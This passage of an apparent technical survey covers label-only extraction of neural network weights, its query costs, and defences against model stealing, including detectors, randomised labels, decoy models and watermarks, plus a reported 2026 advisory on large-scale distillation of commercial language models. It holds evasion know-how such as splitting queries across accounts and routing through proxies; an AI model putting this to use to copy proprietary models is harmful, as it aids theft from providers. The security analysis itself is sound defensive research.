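*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack designed to recover a functionally equivalent deep network. The attack applies to two-class networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether that output is positive. The recovered network's output equals the original's multiplied by an unknown positive number, so the scale ambiguity remains.

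They extracted networks with up to about 100,000 parameters within several hours on one processor core. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, these networks had at most four hidden units, so nearly all the parameters must be weights on a very long input. The attack tries combinations of signs, and its computing time grows in proportion to n · 2^(n² + n + k) for n hidden units in k layers. With two hidden layers, this expression is about 17 million for four units and 5 × 10³⁴ for ten.

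Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed this exponential running time by using a vote to determine signs. In 2025 they tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 units across four hidden layers. They usually recovered the hidden weights to at least 18 bits of precision and found every sign correctly, although 13 units needed a second run.

These tests checked the parts of the attack separately, with help that a real attacker would not have. The program calculated the boundary's direction from the true weights instead of searching for it, and assumed all earlier layers were perfectly correct. It also skipped sorting the bends by unit, which the researchers estimated would take weeks if done naively. Even so, recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours.

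A later version of the paper adds a complete attack without such help, but on a specially built network. Ito and colleagues point out that the network's hidden weights are orthogonal and its biases keep each unit on for about half the inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

Ito and colleagues then extracted trained networks end to end. They found the signs without further queries by comparing each unit's recovered weights with the boundary's direction on both sides of a bend. On the side where the unit is on, its weights contribute to the boundary's direction, so the angle between the two varies more from bend to bend. They also compared this method with the older voting method on a larger network with five hidden layers of 128 units, using exact bends and weights. With 50 bends per unit, the new method got the right sign for 506 of 510 units, and the older one for 337.

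The networks in the complete attack had 784 inputs, ten classes and 16 units in each hidden layer.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of inputs. They measured agreement on random inputs rather than pictures, so the percentages don't show how well the copies would classify digits or clothing. The recovered hidden weights are better evidence, because their directions differed from the true ones by less than 0.00001.

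The attack is very expensive for such small models. It took almost 400,000 queries per parameter on the networks with four hidden layers, which have only 13,546 parameters. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, that would cost about $530,000, and the attack on six hidden layers would cost over $10 million. Training a copy with 100 queries per parameter would cost less than $150. The attack uses nearly all its queries to find and measure bends. Each bend takes about 264,000 queries, probably because the attacker has to search along each of the 784 inputs separately on both sides.

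### Why the output layer needs its own method

The attack by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues recovers every layer except the last. In their CIFAR-10 network, that layer maps 64 features to ten classes and has only 650 of the 935,370 parameters, but the attacker has no working classifier without it.

The method fails on the output layer because it has no ReLUs. A hidden unit bends the decision boundary where it switches on, and the attacker works out the unit's weights from the position of that bend. The logits don't switch on or off. The service only compares them, so the boundary lies where the two highest logits are equal, and all its bends come from earlier layers.

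*Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) gives a method for recovering the output layer and tests it on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The method is polynomial, so adding it to the earlier attack keeps the whole extraction polynomial. The paper also gives faster ways to recover hidden layers that are narrower than the ones before them.

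Once the attacker has the lower layers, the boundary equations from the start of this section apply. For 64 features and ten classes, 584 suitable boundary points would determine the layer up to its scale and common shift. The attacker will already have collected far more points than this while attacking the lower layers. In the experiments by Ito and colleagues, recovering the output layer required no additional queries.

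The recovered columns of W may still differ from the true ones in order and size, because labels, like scores, don't reveal the order or scale of the hidden units.

### Which models are within reach

The attacks on deep networks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any numbers as input, including negative and fractional ones. They also assume that the model computes with high precision. An image service that accepts only ordinary picture files, with 256 levels per colour, doesn't meet the input assumption, because the attacker has to move along the boundary in much finer steps than those files allow.

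Small errors in recovered weights can also make a copy of a larger network much less faithful to the original. Biswas and colleagues combined extraction with training on labels, and gave their program access to the original's gradients, hidden values and weights. On the two smallest artificial networks, their copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the copies agreed on only 56% and 58%, though they were better by three measures than copies trained on labels alone.

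The activation function also made a large difference to their results in some cases. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, as ordinary ReLU does, so a unit that is "off" still passes on some information. In the largest artificial network, they recovered between 51 and 57 units of the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. The advantage did not hold for every layer and architecture.

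Other researchers extended label-only extraction to more kinds of model in 2026:

- **PReLU networks:** Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, widened the range of these networks that an attacker can extract.
- **Convolutional networks:** Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked this type of network, which is common in image recognition.
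- **Graph networks:** These classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extracted models with up to 10,660 parameters. The copies matched the originals on all 8,171 items tested, after 48.68 million queries.

Computing time remains an obstacle too. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) identify sorting bends by unit as the main bottleneck in the 2025 attack, and replace its geometric calculations with algebraic ones. They also describe label-only attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, as an open problem. Existing attacks on max pooling need raw outputs.

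Recovering exact weights from labels alone is much harder for large language models. Carlini and colleagues explain that attacks on whole ReLU networks don't work on these models because the models take tokens instead of continuous inputs, use other activation functions, and contain components such as attention that the attacks can't handle. An attacker who sees only the chosen tokens can't move the input in tiny steps to follow a decision boundary. So far, recovering even the last layer's column space from labels has depended on token biases or some other way to compare logits.

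## What can a provider do against an attacker who needs only labels?

A label-only attack works because the labels are correct. To stop it, a provider has to make some labels wrong, catch the attacker, or use a model that is harder to copy. Each option has a drawback, usually wrong answers for some honest customers or extra computing.

### Wrong answers for unusual inputs

Many attackers have few examples like a model's training data, so they send whatever they can find. Someone copying a classifier of dog breeds might send pictures of cats. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposes giving deliberately wrong answers to queries that are unlike the training data.

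The service decides whether an input is unusual by looking at the model's top score. To make this more reliable, the owner also trains the model on a set of unrelated pictures, for which it should give every class the same score. The owner then trains a second network, the misinformation model, to give wrong answers. The service returns a mixture of the two models' scores:

(1 − s) · f(x) + s · g(x), where s = 1/(1 + exp(1000(m − τ)))

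Here f is the real model, g is the misinformation model, m is the real model's top score and τ is a threshold. The mixture changes abruptly from almost all g to almost all f as m rises past τ. With τ = 0.9, an input with a top score of 0.91 gets almost exactly the real answer (s = 0.00005), and one with 0.89 gets almost pure misinformation.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested attackers who sent 50,000 pictures from unrelated collections. On a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the attacker's copy reached 14.3% accuracy under their defence and 63.6% under MAD, the defence that poisons the copy's training steps. Both defences lowered the classifier's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, so honest customers would get about nine wrong answers per hundred flower pictures instead of two. The abstract reports an accuracy loss of less than 0.5%, but that figure is for milder settings.

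The defence should also disrupt searches for the decision boundary. Two classes tie for the top score there, so that score is at most 0.5. If the threshold is above 0.5, the service gives misinformation at the boundary, where the attacker needs correct labels.

The protection is weakest against an attacker with ordinary inputs, because the service answers those correctly. The grey-box attack on BERT, for example, used real sentences from the task. Kariyappa and Qureshi designed their defence for attackers who lack such data and argue that these attackers would need far more queries to get enough correct answers. This kind of defence did not consistently help in Raj and colleagues' medical imaging tests.

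Customers with unusual but genuine inputs, such as a scan of a rare disease, lose the most. An undefended model would probably give an uncertain answer, which is a useful warning, but the owner has trained the defended model to answer incorrectly.

### Random answers near the decision boundary

The boundary differentially private layer, or *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019), protects the boundary of a two-class model. The model's owner chooses a distance Δ, and the service randomises the label of any input closer to the boundary than Δ.

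A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the service raises and lowers each feature by Δ in turn. If any change flips the label, the input is in the protected zone. This takes up to two extra runs of the model per feature, or up to 226 for a mushroom classifier with 113 features.

Inside the zone, the service returns the true label with probability

1/2 + √(exp(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2exp(ε))

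A smaller ε means more randomness. If an attacker sees two answers from the zone, the odds that the true labels match, or that they differ, are at most exp(ε) to 1. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) reports that Zheng and colleagues used ε = 0.01 in their tests, which makes these odds 1.01 to 1. It also reports that the service then flips 48% of the labels in the zone, but the formula gives 46%.

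In the earlier two-feature model, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the label changes at (0, 0.5) on the line from (0, 0) to (0, 4). With Δ = 0.1, the zone on this line runs from (0, 0.3) to (0, 0.7). Labels there are nearly coin tosses, so bisection could end anywhere in that range.

The formal guarantee covers only two answers at a time, and an attacker can combine many. It therefore doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary more precisely than this "no matter how many queries" they send. The service stores its randomised answers, so repeating a query gives the same label. But a slightly different input gets a new random draw, and the true label is still a little more likely than the false one. A majority vote over about 800 nearly identical inputs on the same side of the boundary would be right about 98% of the time.

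An attacker could also look for the edges of the zone. Suppose they send 400 evenly spaced queries between (0, 0) and (0, 1). The answers are nearly all "positive" up to 0.3, mixed from 0.3 to 0.7, and nearly all "negative" after that. The boundary is halfway between the two edges, at 0.5.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* reports that later researchers broke the defence with a "query-flooding" attack, which sends large numbers of queries. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) says that the defence can't stop a later attack unless the service stores its answers. According to *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), copies in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments came close to 90% agreement when the attacker sent many queries. This is well below the 99% that Tramèr and colleagues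 reached against undefended logistic regression using only labels, so the defence does make copies less faithful.

Most honest customers are unaffected because their inputs are far from the decision boundary. Customers with borderline inputs get an answer little better than random guessing, and asking again returns the same stored answer. These inputs are also the hardest to judge without the model.

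A longer version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, extends the method to more than two classes and proposes a variant in which the randomness fades gradually with distance from the boundary. This would remove the sharp edges an attacker could look for, but some labels outside the zone would then be wrong too.

### Watching the queries

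A provider can try to recognise an attack and block the account instead of changing answers. Juuti and colleagues published the best-known detector, PRADA, in 2019. According to Kariyappa and Qureshi, it measures the distances between a customer's successive queries, on the assumption that attackers send closely related ones.

This assumption fits boundary searches well. Bisection halves the distance between queries at each step, a pattern few honest customers would produce. The attacks that recover exact weights from labels should be even easier to notice, because they need many closely spaced queries for each bend in the boundary.

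An attacker who trains a copy on natural inputs doesn't leave such a pattern. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) notes that PRADA applies only to attackers who make their queries by altering or combining existing examples. Real photographs from another collection are no more closely related to each other than an honest customer's are.

Another early detector fits a decision tree to a customer's queries and the model's answers to estimate how much of the model the customer has learned. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* argues that a decision tree approximates a complex model poorly. The detector also assumes that honest customers' inputs resemble the training data, which may not be true.

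Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts. The label-only attack on softmax regression takes 26,000 queries, or 260 per account if spread over 100 accounts. By Anthropic's figures, the fraudulent accounts that copied Claude averaged about 670 exchanges each, which is no more than plenty of honest customers send.

A provider could analyse all customers' queries together, so that an attacker no longer benefits from splitting queries across accounts. But Zheng and colleagues warn that this causes many false alarms, and that a service that stops answering after an alarm would eventually shut out everyone. The provider also has to keep a long history of its customers' queries, which takes storage and which customers with private data may object to.

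### Answering from a different model

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that an attacker's queries look unusual. The owner keeps the original model private and trains three replacements with different architectures. The service returns the average of the replacements' scores.

The owner trains each replacement against a simulated attacker:

1. Make altered versions of the training pictures by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring them. These stand in for the attacker's queries.
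2. Train a copy to imitate the replacement on the altered pictures.
3. Adjust the replacement to match the original model on the normal pictures while making the copy's imitation worse.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

In the third step, the owner minimises L(original, replacement) − λ · L(copy, replacement). The first term measures how much the original and the replacement disagree on normal pictures, and the second measures how much the copy and the replacement disagree on altered ones. The number λ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk to hinder copying.

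Cheng and colleagues tested the defence against two attacks that generate artificial pictures. One trains a copy on the returned scores, and the other trains it on labels alone. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 copies.

| Task | Attack | Queries | Copy, no defence | Copy, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | scores | 20 million | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | labels | 8 million | 84.7% | 71.0% |
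| CIFAR-100 | scores | 200 million | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | labels | 10 million | 72.6% | 55.8% |

An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run the label-only attack, just as with label-preserving defences. On CIFAR-10, the defence therefore lowers the best copy's accuracy from 87.4% to 71.0%, a drop of 16 percentage points, compared with 47 against the attack that uses scores. On CIFAR-100 the drop is 17 points.

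This is still a real reduction for an attacker who needs only labels, and customers lose no accuracy. The averaged replacements were 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% for the original, and 78.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.7%. Averaging several models often improves accuracy. However, the provider needs more computing power, since it has to train three networks against simulated attackers and then run all three for every query.

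Attackers copied a single replacement most accurately when they used the same architecture as the owner, so Cheng and colleagues combine replacements with different architectures. Averaging the replacements' scores also makes it harder to solve for the last layer. The averaged scores come from three last layers with three different feature vectors, so their log-ratios are no longer linear in any one feature vector.

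The defence also lowered the copy's accuracy when the attacker sent natural pictures, from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues don't report a separate label-only version of this test, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

Their theory adds little reassurance. They prove an upper limit on how much a copy's error can differ between real inputs and the attacker's artificial ones. The limit grows as the two kinds of input become less alike, which they take as support for the design. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the copy will do badly on real inputs.

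### Ten defences for language models

The defences above protect classifiers with a fixed list of classes. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that compares ten defences for language models that return only text. In the defence tests, the attacker sends 1,000 queries to a model with 72 billion parameters and uses the answers to train one with 7 billion.

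Liu and colleagues tested the defences against up to three attacks. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the original model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, 80% of them from real conversations with chatbots. SODA uses the same prompts but trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups.

Three of the defences, PRADA, MMD and SEAT, are detectors that examine queries in batches of 50. MMD compares a whole batch with normal traffic, and SEAT measures how similar the queries in a batch are to each other.

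| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of generated questions but almost none of the natural prompts. PRADA was ineffective against both. The false-alarm figures are very uncertain because there were only four honest batches. A detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

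Three other defences change the answers to make them less useful for training a copy of the model. ADS steers the choice of tokens as the model generates an answer, DOGe retrains the model's last layer, and Trace Rewriting rewords the finished answer. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on six sets of test questions.

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
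| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest reduction was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the nine copies got slightly better. These small effects may reflect the test more than the defences. In a related experiment with other models, a SeqKD copy scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. Most of its ability probably came from the model the attacker started with, leaving little for a defence to remove.

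The remaining four defences are meant to help a provider prove copying afterwards, not prevent it. ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity hide a statistical mark in the answers, which a copy should pick up in training. The marks were hard to find in the copies. For QEDKS, Radioactivity's detector gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which normally counts as overwhelming evidence, but it gave almost the same value for a copy trained on unmarked answers, so the test could have led to a false accusation.

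DuFFin checks whether a suspected copy answers 508 multiple-choice questions the way the original does, without changing the original's answers. When Liu and colleagues paired each of three copies with each of four models that were not copies, the copy scored higher in only two of the twelve pairs. The comparison was hard because three of the four models that were not copies came from the same Qwen family as the original.

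An attacker can try to remove a mark by rewording the answers before training. Translating the answers into French and back lowered the accuracy of copies made from marked answers by 5 to 11 percentage points. Marks could therefore still be worth using if researchers find some that reliably carry over to copies.

### The September 2026 warning

Providers of leading language models face attackers with far more resources than those in the benchmark. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

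These campaigns solve no equations and recover no weights. The companies need only written answers, so restricting log-probabilities doesn't get in their way.

The advisory also describes how the companies avoid detection. They send requests through the providers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers, some of which hide who the customer is. They also use a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get round regional restrictions. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another.

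The agencies recommend that providers watch accounts as well as prompts. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance and a subscription with far more use than one person would need. Providers could use these signs to catch an attacker whose prompts look natural, which the detectors in the benchmark failed to do. Because the companies spread their requests over many services, the agencies also want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they see.

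The advisory also recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying. This is close to Kariyappa and Qureshi's idea, but the provider can choose whom to mislead by account instead of by input. Customers with unusual questions would then still get good answers, but an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse ones without knowing it. According to the advisory, the companies also run quality checks on the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.
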